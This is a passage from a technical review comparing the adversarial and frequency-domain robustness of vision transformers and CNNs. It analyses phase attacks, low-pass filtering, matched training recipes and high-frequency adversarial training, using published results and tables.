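The optimiser's settings could also affect the comparison between attack types. Adam's first step moves each variable by about the learning rate, which was 0.005 for all three attacks. In a pixel attack, this changes every pixel value by about 0.005 and takes the image to about 46 dB. In a phase attack, it turns every phase by about 0.005 radians, which gives about 58 dB for an image whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. Later steps can shrink the perturbation, but the phase attack starts with much finer steps.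 Comparing two networks under the same attack avoids this problem, so the finding that transformers are weaker than ResNets under phase attacks is more secure than the finding that phase attacks beat pixel attacks on transformers.

### Why a phase attack favours low frequencies

A phase attack can change a wave only in proportion to the wave's strength. If a Fourier coefficient has magnitude M and the attacker turns its phase by an angle δ, the coefficient moves by

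$$\left|M e^{i(\phi+\delta)} - M e^{i\phi}\right| = 2M\left|\sin\frac{\delta}{2}\right| \approx M|\delta|$$

where the approximation holds for small angles. Suppose a picture contains a wave of 2 cycles per side that swings 0.2 above and below the average, and that the strength of other waves follows the usual rule for photographs, with power falling as the square of frequency. Turning the phase of every wave by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, has these effects:

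| Cycles per side | Height of the original wave | Height of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.0200 |
| 14 | 0.029 | 0.0029 |
| 56 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

Shifting the phase of both waves by the same angle changes the 2-cycle wave by about 5 brightness steps and the 56-cycle wave by less than a fifth of a step, a 28-fold difference. Across a whole 224-pixel image, shifting every frequency by the same angle would put about 60% of the perturbation's energy below 16 cycles per side, where only 1.6% of the coefficients lie.

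Phase attacks are also limited in how much they can change high frequencies. The largest change comes from shifting a wave by half a cycle, which reverses it and produces a change twice the wave's height. In the example, a phase attack could add at most 0.014 at 56 cycles. A pixel attack doesn't have this limit and could add a strong wave where the picture had almost none.

An ideal optimiser would overcome much of this bias. The loss penalises changes to pixels, not phase angles, so a large phase shift in a weak wave incurs the same penalty as a small shift in a strong wave if both change the pixels by the same amount. But Adam starts by shifting every phase by about the same angle, and the search may stop before it has corrected the imbalance. This could explain why limiting the attack to high frequencies helped against ResNet-50, since the limit would have removed low-frequency changes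 that reduced image quality without doing enough to fool the model.

### Is phase vulnerability a separate weakness?

Much of what Kim, Kim and Lee call vulnerability to phase could be vulnerability to low frequencies. The phase attack is biased towards low frequencies, its changes to the transformers' images were mostly at low frequencies, and it was weakest against ViT-B when it was restricted to high frequencies.

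The magnitude attack favours the same frequencies as the phase attack, so comparing the two helps test whether phase itself matters. Multiplying a coefficient's magnitude M by 1.1 moves the coefficient by 0.1M, almost exactly as far as turning its phase by 0.1 radians. If only the frequency of the change mattered, the two attacks should have been about equally strong. Kim, Kim and Lee found that the phase attack was usually stronger, which suggests that phase matters too. This is probably because a phase attack can distort shapes by moving their edges, while a magnitude attack mostly changes the strength of patterns that stay in place.

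This evidence isn't conclusive, because Kim, Kim and Lee reported the spectrum of the changes only for the phase attack. The optimised magnitude attack may have changed a different mix of frequencies. The phase attack was also the only one they restricted to separate frequency bands. Running a pixel attack within the same low-frequency band would show whether changing phase itself helps an attacker.

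Results for Swin also count against treating vulnerability to phase attacks and to low-frequency attacks as the same weakness. Kim, Kim and Lee found Swin-B more vulnerable to phase attacks than ViT-B and ViT-L. Malik and colleagues limited PGD perturbations to low frequencies and found that Swin kept far more accuracy than the ViTs. If phase attacks were just low-frequency attacks, the networks should have ranked in the same order in both tests. But the two groups used different attacks and different trained models, so the disagreement may also mean that neither ranking is a stable property of the architecture.

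Evidence from vision-language models supports a separate role for phase. In *Forbid Your Attention*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) attacked four such models with three existing methods, then split each attacked image into magnitude and phase. Images that combined the attacked phase with the original magnitude fooled the models almost as often as the complete attack, while images that combined the attacked magnitude with the original phase were much less effective. The attacks did not target phase, so this result doesn't depend on the bias in a phase attack. But Liu and colleagues tested no CNN classifiers, so the result may hold for image models in general, not only transformers.

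### The linearity analysis

Kim, Kim and Lee also proposed a reason why phase attacks work well on transformers. A pixel attack adds its perturbation to the image, which is a linear operation. A transformer's response is strongly nonlinear, so a larger step in the same direction may not push its internal features further towards the wrong class. A phase attack changes the image nonlinearly, which they argued moves the features more effectively.

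To test the idea, they moved from the original image X to the attacked image in small steps, using images X + εδ, where δ is the full perturbation and ε here runs from 0 to 1. At each point they measured the angle between the direction in which the features had just moved and the direction in which they moved next. An angle of zero means the features kept moving in a straight line, and a large angle means they turned sharply. For ViT-B and Swin-B, the path had sharp turns under the pixel attack and stayed nearly straight under the phase attack.

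The measurement is weaker evidence for their explanation than it seems. Both paths consist of the original image plus a growing fraction of a fixed perturbation, so both are straight lines in pixel space. The phase attack's nonlinearity changes the image at the end of the path, but the path to it is still straight. The difference in the angles must therefore come from the direction or size of the perturbations. For instance, a transformer's features may change more smoothly when the perturbation is smooth.

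The published plots show only a few images for two transformers and include no ResNet, so the test doesn't show that transformers respond differently from CNNs, although the curvature of a network's features is also a rival explanation for the robustness gap. An analysis of attention maps is also inconclusive, because the pixel attack worked best on DeiT-S but changed its attention least. At about 50 dB, DeiT-S's maps before and after the attack had an average correlation of 0.918 for the pixel attack, 0.886 for the phase attack and 0.873 for the magnitude attack.

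### What networks use in clean images

Kim, Kim and Lee also ran two experiments on ordinary recognition instead of attacks. In the first, they reduced all the magnitudes or all the phases of an image by the same percentage. Both ResNet-50 and ViT-B lost more accuracy from reducing the phases than from reducing the magnitudes. With the magnitudes reduced by 90%, ViT-B still classified 85.6% of the images correctly.

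Multiplying every magnitude by 0.1 mainly tests how a model handles changes in brightness. Because the Fourier transform is linear, every pixel value is also multiplied by 0.1. The picture becomes much darker, but its shapes and the relative strengths of its waves stay the same. Multiplying every phase by 0.1 moves the waves out of alignment and scrambles the picture. ViT-B's high accuracy with scaled magnitudes shows that it copes well with dark images, but provides little evidence about whether it uses information in the magnitudes.

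In the second, more informative experiment, Kim, Kim and Lee combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another, for every possible pair, and recorded which image's class the network chose.

| Network | Class of the phase image | Class of the magnitude image | Some other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.04% | 0.11% | 97.85% |
| ViT-B | 33.92% | 0.26% | 65.82% |

With 1,000 classes, a random guess would match either image about 0.1% of the time. ViT-B recognised the phase image in a third of cases, while ResNet-50 hardly ever did. But ResNet-50 didn't follow the magnitude image either, so the result doesn't show that CNNs rely on magnitude while ViTs rely on phase. ResNet-50 seems to have been unable to recognise most of the mixed images. ViT-B's extra pre-training may also have helped it recognise them.

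The idea for the test came from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), whose *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* argued that CNNs depend too much on magnitude. They showed examples of images combining the magnitude of one image with the phase of another, where a CNN chose the class of the magnitude image but people recognised the phase image. They then trained CNNs on such mixtures, labelled with the class of the phase image. On a version of CIFAR-10 with noise, blur and other common corruptions, their best variant cut the error of a ResNeXt from 27.5% to 9.1%. This suggests that a CNN can learn to cope with changes in magnitude if training rewards it, although the result doesn't directly measure the CNN's use of phase.

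A CNN may also depend on phase in a way that swapping phases between input images doesn't reveal. Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, made the swap inside trained networks. One experiment took the spatial Fourier transform of feature maps and combined the magnitudes from one image with the phases from another. After a swap near the second block of a ResNet-50, the network chose the class of the image that supplied the phases about 70% of the time, out of 100 classes.

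Yıldırım also swapped the signs of individual activations, which are the closest equivalent of phase for real numbers. A ViT-B/16 followed the image that supplied the signs from its first block onwards, reaching 91% by the last. ResNet-50 did so only in its last few blocks, where it reached 88%, and only if the swap came before the activation function set negative values to zero. An activation's sign is not the phase of a wave in the image, so these figures don't measure vulnerability to phase attacks. But they suggest that the large gap in Kim, Kim and Lee's table reflects how well each network handles a mixed input image, rather than a complete absence of phase information in CNNs.

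### Low-pass filtering of attacked images

The most recent evidence for a low-frequency weakness in ViTs comes from Chen and colleagues, who applied low-pass filters to attacked images. They found that middle and high frequencies harmed CNNs, while low and middle frequencies were already enough to harm transformers. On CIFAR-10, they compared four CNNs (ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-28-10, VGG-16 and DenseNet) with ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B.

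Chen and colleagues found the same contrast between the two families when they repeated the tests with single-step FGSM, Carlini–Wagner, 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The contrast is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one attack algorithm. The three attacks with an L-infinity limit used a budget of 8/255.

All three datasets contain small images, the largest being TinyImageNet's at 64 pixels a side. A standard ViT-B/16 would cut a 32×32-pixel image into only four patches, so researchers often enlarge the images to 224 pixels a side first. Chen and colleagues don't state the input size for ViT-B/16 or whether they enlarged the images.

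Enlarging the images could produce part of their result. They report each cut-off as a fraction of the image's full frequency range. If they attacked and filtered enlarged CIFAR images, whose content fills only the lowest seventh of that range, a low-pass filter set at one seventh would restore nearly everything useful. Raising the cut-off further would mostly add perturbation, so accuracy would start to fall at a low fraction of the range. A CNN that received the 32-pixel original would reach the same point only near the top of its range. The ViT would then seem more sensitive to low frequencies because of how the cut-off is scaled. This would not happen if they filtered the images before enlarging them.

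The perturbations also came from unrestricted attacks, so the curves don't show how well an attacker confined to low frequencies would do. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in adversarially trained CNNs, so it isn't unique to transformers. Despite the problems with their optimiser, Kim, Kim and Lee's phase attacks on ImageNet are better evidence of a low-frequency weakness in ViTs, because the images are larger and the attacks could adapt to the frequencies available.

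### Larger budgets

A difference in frequency sensitivity can affect robustness only if some attacks fail. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, unfiltered PGD defeated both Chen and colleagues' ordinary CNNs and their ordinary transformers, so an attacker doesn't need to know which frequencies a network is most sensitive to.

The band-limited attacks in *Same Answer, Different Representations* lead to the same conclusion for a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, tested on 400 questions. Each PGD step removed the frequencies outside the chosen band and then applied the limit of 8/255.

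| Attack | Success rate | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 81.3% | 95.3% |
| Low frequencies only | 79.0% | 95.5% |
| High frequencies only | 82.3% | 94.8% |

With 400 questions, each success rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the three attacks are practically equal. Random noise also changed about half of the answers on average, whether it contained low frequencies, high frequencies or both. The model was so easy to disturb that these tests could hardly have revealed greater sensitivity to one band. A smaller perturbation budget might reveal a difference, but at 8/255, resistance to high-frequency perturbations would not have usefully protected this model.

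The choice of frequency band may still matter for weaker attackers. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, attacked several models without access to their gradients. They added noise to a small number of Fourier coefficients, tried up to 20 versions at each of five steps and kept the one that moved the model's answer furthest in the desired direction. They used high frequencies to change the models' assessments of how real an image looked, and a narrow ring of middle frequencies to change the models' captions.

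The effects were often modest. When Qwen2-VL-7B rated how real images looked on a ten-point scale, the attack moved the average rating by 0.1 to 0.7 points, depending on the dataset. The share of photographs the model judged real fell from 91.6% to 91.0% on COCO, but from 89.0% to 71.5% on CIFAR-10. These experiments can't show whether such models are weaker at low frequencies, because Vice and colleagues left that band out. Changes there were visible, and they wanted an attack that people wouldn't notice.

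## How much of the frequency difference comes from training rather than architecture?

Most of the comparisons so far used public models, which differ in training as well as architecture. A ViT might use less fine detail than a CNN because of its patches and attention, or because it was trained on different data with a different recipe. Researchers can separate these causes by training different architectures in the same way, or one architecture in many ways.

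### ViT-B and ResNets with the same augmentations

Bai and colleagues used the same augmentations for ViT-B and two ResNets in their filtering test, where ViT-B did better than both ResNets on low-pass images and worse on high-pass ones. ResNet-101 is the more useful comparison because it is almost as accurate as ViT-B on unfiltered images. ResNet-50 is about two points less accurate, so ViT-B's lead over it on low-pass images may partly reflect higher overall accuracy. Overall accuracy can't explain the high-pass result, because ResNet-50 did better there despite being less accurate.

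The difference in frequency reliance therefore remains when the augmentations match. Park and Kim also found a frequency difference between a ViT and a ResNet trained with the same recipe, although their noise test measured sensitivity rather than reliance.

The length of training may also have differed. Bai and colleagues trained ViT-B for 300 epochs, or passes through the training images. Elsewhere in the paper, they list a ResNet-50 with the same 79.8% accuracy that they trained for 800 epochs, and this may be the network from the filtering test. Longer training could matter because Ortega Caro and colleagues found that perturbations against a ResNet-18 moved to higher frequencies as the network trained.

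Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, ran the low-pass half of the test on public models. Removing high frequencies greatly reduced ResNets' accuracy but affected ViTs much less. This agrees with the better-matched comparison, but the models were trained differently, so it adds little evidence about the cause of the frequency difference.

It is also uncertain which frequencies Bai and colleagues removed, because their printed formula describes a cross-shaped filter and may be a misprint for a square one. The two versions differ greatly for a 224-pixel image and a filter size of 10, the setting in one of their later experiments:

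| Version of the filter | Coefficients kept by low-pass | Coefficients kept by high-pass |
|---|---|---|
| As printed (cross) | 4,807 (9.6%) | 81 (0.2%) |
| Square | 121 (0.2%) | 3,951 (7.9%) |

Every network received the same filtered pictures, so the ranking of the networks holds whatever the filter's shape, but the shape affects what the ranking means. If the filter was cross-shaped, ViT-B's weakness applies only to patterns that are fine both across and down the image, and the low-pass pictures on which it did well still contained some very fine detail.

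### Changing how a ViT is trained

Bai and colleagues then kept ViT-B and changed its training. One change was distillation from a CNN, RegNetY-16GF. For each training image, half of the loss came from the correct label and half from the CNN's predicted label. ViT-B's accuracy rose from 82.0% to 83.6%, mainly because it used high frequencies better.

With a Swin-B as the teacher, accuracy rose only to 82.8%, and the student gained less on high-pass images. A ViT can thus acquire some of a CNN's frequency reliance from the CNN's predicted labels alone. This is consistent with the results for the distilled DeiT-S, which, like the ResNets, was most vulnerable to pixel attacks rather than phase attacks.

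Augmentation also matters. A ViT-B trained without any of three common augmentations reached 76.7%. Adding each one separately improved accuracy, but the order of the gains on low-pass images was the reverse of the order on high-pass images:

| Augmentation | What it does | Accuracy | Rank on low-pass images | Rank on high-pass images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | Pastes a rectangle from one picture into another | 80.8% | 1 | 3 |
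| Mixup | Blends two pictures | 79.9% | 2 | 2 |
| RandAugment | Applies random changes, such as rotation or higher contrast | 78.8% | 3 | 1 |

ViT-B appears to depend more on low frequencies when trained with CutMix than when trained with RandAugment, even though the architecture is identical. Standard ViT recipes combine all three augmentations, so the measured dependence on low frequencies varies with the mixture.

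Pre-training also affects which frequencies a model relies on. Bai and colleagues found that pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which they call ImageNet-22K, raised accuracy to 84.5% and improved the use of high frequencies. In the earlier comparisons, the ViTs had been pre-trained on this dataset and most of the CNNs had not. The finding is evidence against the extra data having caused the ViTs to rely less on fine detail.

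SimMIM, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images without labels, helped even more at high frequencies. It used only the standard ImageNet images, so the gain didn't require extra data. However, the baseline in both comparisons was the 76.7% model. If the pre-trained models were fine-tuned with stronger augmentation, that may explain some of the improvement.

### Transformers that use more fine detail

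Architecture also matters among transformers. Bai and colleagues compared ViT-B with three other transformers of roughly similar size: ConViT-B (82.3%), Twins-SVT-L (83.7%) and Swin-B (83.5%). All four performed similarly on low-pass images, but the three newer designs did better than ViT-B on high-pass ones.

ConViT has attention layers that can behave like convolutions, while Swin and Twins process the image at several scales, starting with a fine grid. Bai and colleagues credit these features for the models' improvement over ViT-B on fine detail. They trained Swin-B with the original Swin recipe, not the one they used for ViT-B, so training may account for part of its improvement. Even so, a network can use self-attention throughout and still do better than ViT-B on fine detail, so the weakness they found in ViT-B shouldn't be attributed to transformers in general.

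### Adversarial training to improve ordinary accuracy

Bai and colleagues reasoned that if ViTs make poor use of high frequencies, training on altered high frequencies might help. Their method, HAT, uses adversarial training to improve accuracy on ordinary images instead of to defend against attacks. The version restricted to a frequency band minimises

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\Big(\alpha L(\theta,x+M(\delta),y) + \beta L_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta,x+M(\delta),x)\Big)$$

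The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is the loss on an adversarial version, where M keeps only the chosen frequencies of the perturbation. The last term penalises differences between the network's predictions for the two images. The filter is applied during the search for δ, so the attack is band-limited rather than filtered afterwards.

The perturbation budget was 2/255, with three PGD steps, α = 3 and β = 0.01. The first 200 of the 300 epochs used adversarial training, and the rest used ordinary training. The final version of HAT omits the filter and uses all frequencies.

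| Training of ViT-B | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 300 epochs | 82.0% |
| Ordinary, 690 epochs | 82.4% |
| With low-frequency perturbations | 81.9% |
| With high-frequency perturbations | 83.0% |
| With perturbations at all frequencies (HAT) | 83.2% |

The 690-epoch run uses about as much computation as HAT, so extra computation explains at most a third of HAT's gain. With 50,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 0.17 points. The gain from high-frequency perturbations is therefore probably real, but the difference between the high-frequency and all-frequency versions could be due to chance.

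Training with high-frequency perturbations also raised accuracy on high-pass images, as Bai and colleagues had predicted. But this experiment used a filter size of 10 for both bands, so they covered only the extremes of the spectrum. With a square filter, the low band stops at 5 cycles per side and the high band starts above 107, close to the limit of 112. Photographs contain very little energy at such high frequencies, so learning to use detail there seems unlikely to explain a full point of accuracy. The perturbations may instead have regularised the network, making it harder to fit accidental patterns in the training images.

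The failure of the low-frequency version is hard to interpret for a related reason. A square low-pass filter would have left the attacker only 121 waves per colour channel, compared with 3,951 for the high-pass filter, so the low-frequency perturbations may have been too weak to change what the network learned. If the filter was a cross, the low-pass version would have left more waves than the high-pass version, and this objection would not apply.

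HAT helped other architectures as well as ViTs, adding 1.2 points for ViT-B, 0.5 for Swin-B, 0.4 for ResNet-50 and 0.6 for ViP-Small/7, a network built from MLPs. The smaller gains for Swin-B and ResNet-50 fit the idea that HAT makes up for poor use of high frequencies, since both networks already used them better than ViT-B. But both still improved, so HAT must do something besides correct a weakness specific to ViTs.

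Fourier heat maps show that HAT made ViT-B less sensitive to added waves, especially at high frequencies. A training method can thus improve a network's use of fine detail while making it less sensitive to noise in the same frequency range. Someone who inferred frequency reliance from the heat maps would wrongly conclude that HAT reduced ViT-B's use of high frequencies.

Bai and colleagues tested the finished models on corrupted photographs, sketches and other unusual images, but report no adversarial attacks on the models. Such attacks would help test the frequency explanation, which predicts that a ViT that uses more high-frequency content should be easier to attack. They would still not isolate the effect of frequency, because adversarial training itself improves resistance to attacks.

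### Forty-eight versions of one CNN

In the largest set of measurements, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 models that shared one architecture, ResNet-50, and differed only in training. All were trained only on ImageNet images.

They divided each network's accuracy on filtered images by its accuracy on ordinary ones, so that a generally better classifier has no advantage. The low-frequency score averages this ratio over four square filters that keep the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the frequency range, or up to about 11, 22, 33 and 44 cycles per side. The high-frequency score is the same average over high-pass filters, which apparently keep the top 10% to 40%.

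| Training of ResNet-50 | Ordinary accuracy | Low-frequency score | High-frequency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| DINO | 75.3% | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| MoCo v3, 100 epochs | 68.9% | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| MoCo v3, 1,000 epochs | 74.6% | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| PRIME | 76.9% | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 54.5% | 0.78 | 0.00 |

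DINO and MoCo v3 train the network without labels and add a classifier afterwards. PRIME, DeepAugment and AugMix augment the training images with varied distortions.

The DINO network and the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix have almost the same accuracy on ordinary images. On low-pass images, which lack fine detail, the DINO network averages about 33% and the other about 64%. Training alone can therefore nearly double a CNN's accuracy on the test where ViTs most often appear to differ from CNNs. If training isn't matched, a ViT could appear better or worse than a ResNet-50 depending on which ResNet-50 the researcher used.

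The two scores can rise together. DeepAugment and AugMix combined raised both, so the network tolerated the loss of high frequencies better and also recognised more objects from high frequencies alone. Saying that a network "prefers" one end of the spectrum can hide this. Bai and colleagues' plots compare the two ends separately, which is safer.

Training MoCo v3 for ten times as many epochs raised ordinary accuracy by almost six points but hardly changed the low-frequency score. This makes it slightly less worrying that the compared ViT-B and ResNet-50 were trained for different lengths of time, although MoCo's training without labels may behave differently from ordinary training.

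The high-frequency score is less informative because it covers frequencies above about 67 cycles per side, where most of the networks recognise almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues showed that MobileNetV1, a standard CNN, can still recognise many pictures after a filter removes only the frequencies below 10 cycles. Differences in how networks use detail between 10 and 67 cycles would barely affect the score.

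Adversarial training raised the low-frequency score and reduced the high-frequency score to zero, whereas high-frequency adversarial training (HAT) improved ViT-B's results on high-pass images. HAT and its variants keep an ordinary loss on the unaltered images, use a small budget and finish with 100 epochs of ordinary training, which could explain the difference. The size of the budget is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the ResNet results change in the same direction even at a budget of 0.5/255.

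Gavrikov and Keuper ran the same tests on ViT-B/16 models trained only on ImageNet, using recipes that included DeiT, DINO and masked autoencoding (learning to reconstruct hidden patches). They report these scores only in plots, and the recipes don't match those of the ResNets one to one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

### Does architecture or training predict frequency use better?

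Whether a network is a ViT or a CNN only roughly predicts which frequencies it uses. The plain ViT does seem to use lower frequencies, even when part of the training is matched. But training can greatly change which frequencies a network of either type uses, and details such as patch size and model depth seem to matter too.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) show effects of both training and architecture in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. They fine-tuned three image encoders from OpenAI's CLIP on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs with the same settings. To measure frequency sensitivity, they gradually replaced one frequency band of an image with the same band from an image of a different class. They recorded how much the network's class scores changed along the way, relative to the change in the image, then divided the low-frequency result by the high-frequency result.

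The ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity was 3.18 for ViT-B/16, 1.59 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for ResNet-101. The ViT had the highest ratio, as the frequency explanation predicts. But the two ResNets differed more from each other (by a factor of 2.8) than ResNet-50 did from the ViT (a factor of 2).

Ten epochs of identical fine-tuning reversed the ranking of the ResNets, so the ranking is not a fixed property of the architecture. Before fine-tuning, the sensitivities that Chang and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 give ratios of about 0.8 for ResNet-50 and 1.1 for ResNet-101.

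Smaller design changes also affected the ratio. Replacing ResNet-50's activation function with a smoother one before fine-tuning raised its ratio to as much as 2.42. Rescaling the ViT's normalisation layers produced ratios between 2.64 and 3.31. The ViT's ratio stayed above those of both ResNets in every setting tested, which is some evidence that architecture has a lasting effect.

CIFAR-10's small images weaken that evidence. If Chang and colleagues separated the frequency bands after enlarging the images to the 224×224 pixels these CLIP models take, the high band (the top fifth of the range) would contain little except artifacts of the enlargement.

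Newer ViTs also differ widely depending on how they were pre-trained. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) removed frequencies below 32 cycles from images. DINOv3, which learns without captions or labels, kept 65% of its ordinary accuracy, while CLIP kept 49%. The DINOv3 model was a ViT-B/16, as was the smaller of the two CLIP models in the paper, so the general architecture is unlikely to explain the gap.

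Bensaid and colleagues present this as a test of what the encoder's output retains, which may differ from how much a network relies on fine detail when it classifies ordinary images. DINOv3's result does show that patches and attention can preserve much of the fine detail. It is also consistent with the low score of the ResNet-50 trained with the original DINO, which lost more accuracy than most when the fine detail was missing. Training without labels may encourage both architectures to use fine detail, but the two tests are too different to establish this.

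Experiments with a shared training recipe suggest that the important architectural contrast may not be between attention and convolution. *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception* compared networks that had the same overall layout and augmentations but mixed information between positions differently. It measured shape bias, which is how often a network classifies an object by its outline when outline and surface texture suggest different classes.

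With matching augmentations, networks that mix positions with adjustable Fourier filters had a stronger shape bias than both ConvFormer, which uses convolution, and CAFormer, which combines convolution with attention. So the way a network mixes positions still affects shape bias, but adding attention to convolution was not enough to match the Fourier networks.

Shape bias is only a rough guide to frequency reliance. Across the 48 ResNet-50s, Gavrikov and Keuper found a correlation of 0.66 between shape bias and the low-frequency score, but there were clear exceptions. For example, a ResNet-50 trained on images with artificially altered textures had a shape bias of 0.81, compared with 0.21 for the standard network, but its low-frequency score was lower (0.56 against 0.63).

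Patch size is another possible influence. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) found that blurring or shrinking test images increased shape bias in almost all the models tested, including ResNets and ViTs. The effect was particularly strong in OpenCLIP models with 14-pixel rather than 32-pixel patches. The paper suggests that smaller patches may lead a model to use more high-frequency texture, which agrees with Ortega Caro and colleagues' finding that smaller patches gave higher-frequency perturbations. However, public models with different patch sizes often also differ in model size and training. Training a ViT with several patch sizes under one recipe, then filtering its test images, would show how much of the effect comes from the patches.

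## Does the robustness gap survive matched and adversarial training?

Plain ViTs trained with the same augmentations as ResNets still use less fine detail. If these ViTs are also more robust than the ResNets, the difference in frequency use may explain why, but it need not be the cause. If they are equally robust, using lower frequencies is not enough to make a ViT more robust than a CNN.

Frequency could still affect robustness even if ViTs and convolutional networks were equally robust. For example, relying on low frequencies could add ten points to a ViT's robust accuracy while its large patches subtract ten, leaving no gap. Arguing from equal robustness that frequency has no effect also requires measuring frequency use and robustness on the same trained networks, because training changes both, and using attacks weak enough that some networks still classify some images correctly.

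### A ResNet-50 and a ViT of similar size

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared a ResNet-50 of about 25 million parameters with a ViT-B of about 86 million, with the two trained on different data for different lengths of time. They instead trained the smaller DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs. The two networks reached almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, 76.8% and 76.9%.

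Bai, Mei and colleagues found that under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. They tested on 50,000 images, so the choice of images can't explain the difference. Shao, Shi and colleagues found a much larger gap between public models at the same budget, with DeiT-S scoring 30.2% and ResNeXt-50 scoring 13.2%. The transformer's lead was thus about 4 points in the fairer comparison instead of 17, although the CNNs in the two studies differ slightly. At 4/255, both of Bai, Mei and colleagues' networks scored 0.0%.

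The remaining 4 points may not come from the architecture either, because the training still differed. DeiT-S was trained with the AdamW optimiser and with RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, while ResNet-50 was trained with stochastic gradient descent and none of those augmentations. The same augmentations change which frequencies a ViT uses, so they could affect both the frequency difference and the robustness gap.

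Bai, Mei and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S's optimiser, schedule and augmentations, and it reached 76.3% accuracy. They report its robustness on corrupted and unusual photographs, but not under small adversarial perturbations. On ImageNet-C, a test with noise, blur and other corruptions, its error score was 55.6, compared with 48.0 for DeiT-S. The ViT's advantage on corrupted images therefore survived matched training, but we don't know whether its small advantage under AutoAttack would have survived too.

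In another experiment, they attacked both networks by pasting textured patches over up to 10% of each image. DeiT-S had 47.7% accuracy under this attack and ResNet-50 had 19.7%, but a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix and RandAugment had 52.4%. Pasted patches are very different from small perturbations, so this result provides little evidence about the role of frequency. It does show how misleading unmatched augmentation can be, because a 28-point gap between architectures disappeared when the CNN was trained with two of the ViT's augmentations.

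### Is a shared recipe fair?

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, argue that using similar training for both architectures puts one of them at a disadvantage. DeiT-S normally trains for 300 epochs with further regularisation, and Bai, Mei and colleagues themselves found that it reaches 79.9% when trained that way. Pinto and colleagues instead compared public networks trained with the recipes their designers had chosen. Shao, Shi and colleagues defended their own use of public models in the same way.

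The comparison covered two transformers, ViT and Swin, and two convolutional networks, BiT and ConvNeXt, and neither family did better throughout. On images whose shape and texture suggest different classes, ViT-B/16 classified 30.8% correctly and ConvNeXt-B 30.6%. Among the larger models, ViT-L/16 scored 47.2% and ConvNeXt-L 35.2%, but Swin-L, also a transformer, scored only 30.1%. If texture is a rough proxy for fine detail, then attention alone does not make a network ignore fine detail.

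The main comparison tests the networks on unusual images and measures how reliable their confidence is, but it includes no attacks with an L-infinity or L2 limit. Its results are therefore evidence against a general advantage for transformers, though they don't settle the adversarial question. Its approach also suits someone choosing a network to use, who wants each candidate at its best. A researcher who wants to know whether architecture causes a difference has to hold training fixed and accept that the shared recipe may suit one network better.

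More recent work has not replaced these comparisons. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) says early claims about ViTs often rested on unfair comparisons, and reports that CNNs can match or beat ViTs against PGD under controlled conditions. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also cites the comparison by Bai, Mei and colleagues, along with a 2024 regularisation method that made ViTs more robust than CNNs. It describes this literature as largely empirical, with no analysis of attention's role in adversarial training.

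### How much training changes a single architecture

The networks that Shao, Shi and colleagues tested include four with essentially the same ViT-B/16 architecture:

| Training of ViT-B/16 | Extra images | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack, ε = 0.001 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT recipe | None | 81.3% | 20.4% | 0.3% |
| Original ViT | ImageNet-21K | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% |
| DeiT recipe with distillation | None | 81.8% | 42.7% | 3.4% |
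| Sharpness-aware minimisation | None | 76.7% | 59.8% | 26.0% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose loss stays low when each training step moves them slightly in the worst direction:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert e\rVert \le \rho} L(w+e)$$

where w is the network's weights, e is the change to them and ρ limits its size. The method never perturbs the images, but changes to weights and changes to images are related. If W is the patch embedding's weight matrix, x is a patch and δ is a perturbation of it, then

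$$W(x+\delta) = (W+E)\,x, \qquad E = \frac{W\delta x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

A small change to the weights can therefore have the same effect as a small change to the patch. The effects match exactly for only one patch at a time, because the same weights process all 196 patches.

The sharpness-aware ViT is 20 points more robust than the original ViT at an attack budget of 0.001. Some of that difference could come from the original ViT's pre-training. But the sharpness-aware ViT is also 39 points more robust than DeiT-B, and both of those networks learned from ImageNet alone. That difference is larger than the 27 points between the original ViT-B/16 and ResNeXt-50, so two ViTs can differ more in robustness than a ViT and a CNN do. Even the sharpness-aware ViT kept only 0.1% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, so its advantage is confined to very small attacks.

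Shao, Shi and colleagues did not run their filtered attacks on the sharpness-aware ViT. Sharpness-aware training may have made the network rely more on low frequencies, in which case its robustness would fit the frequency explanation.

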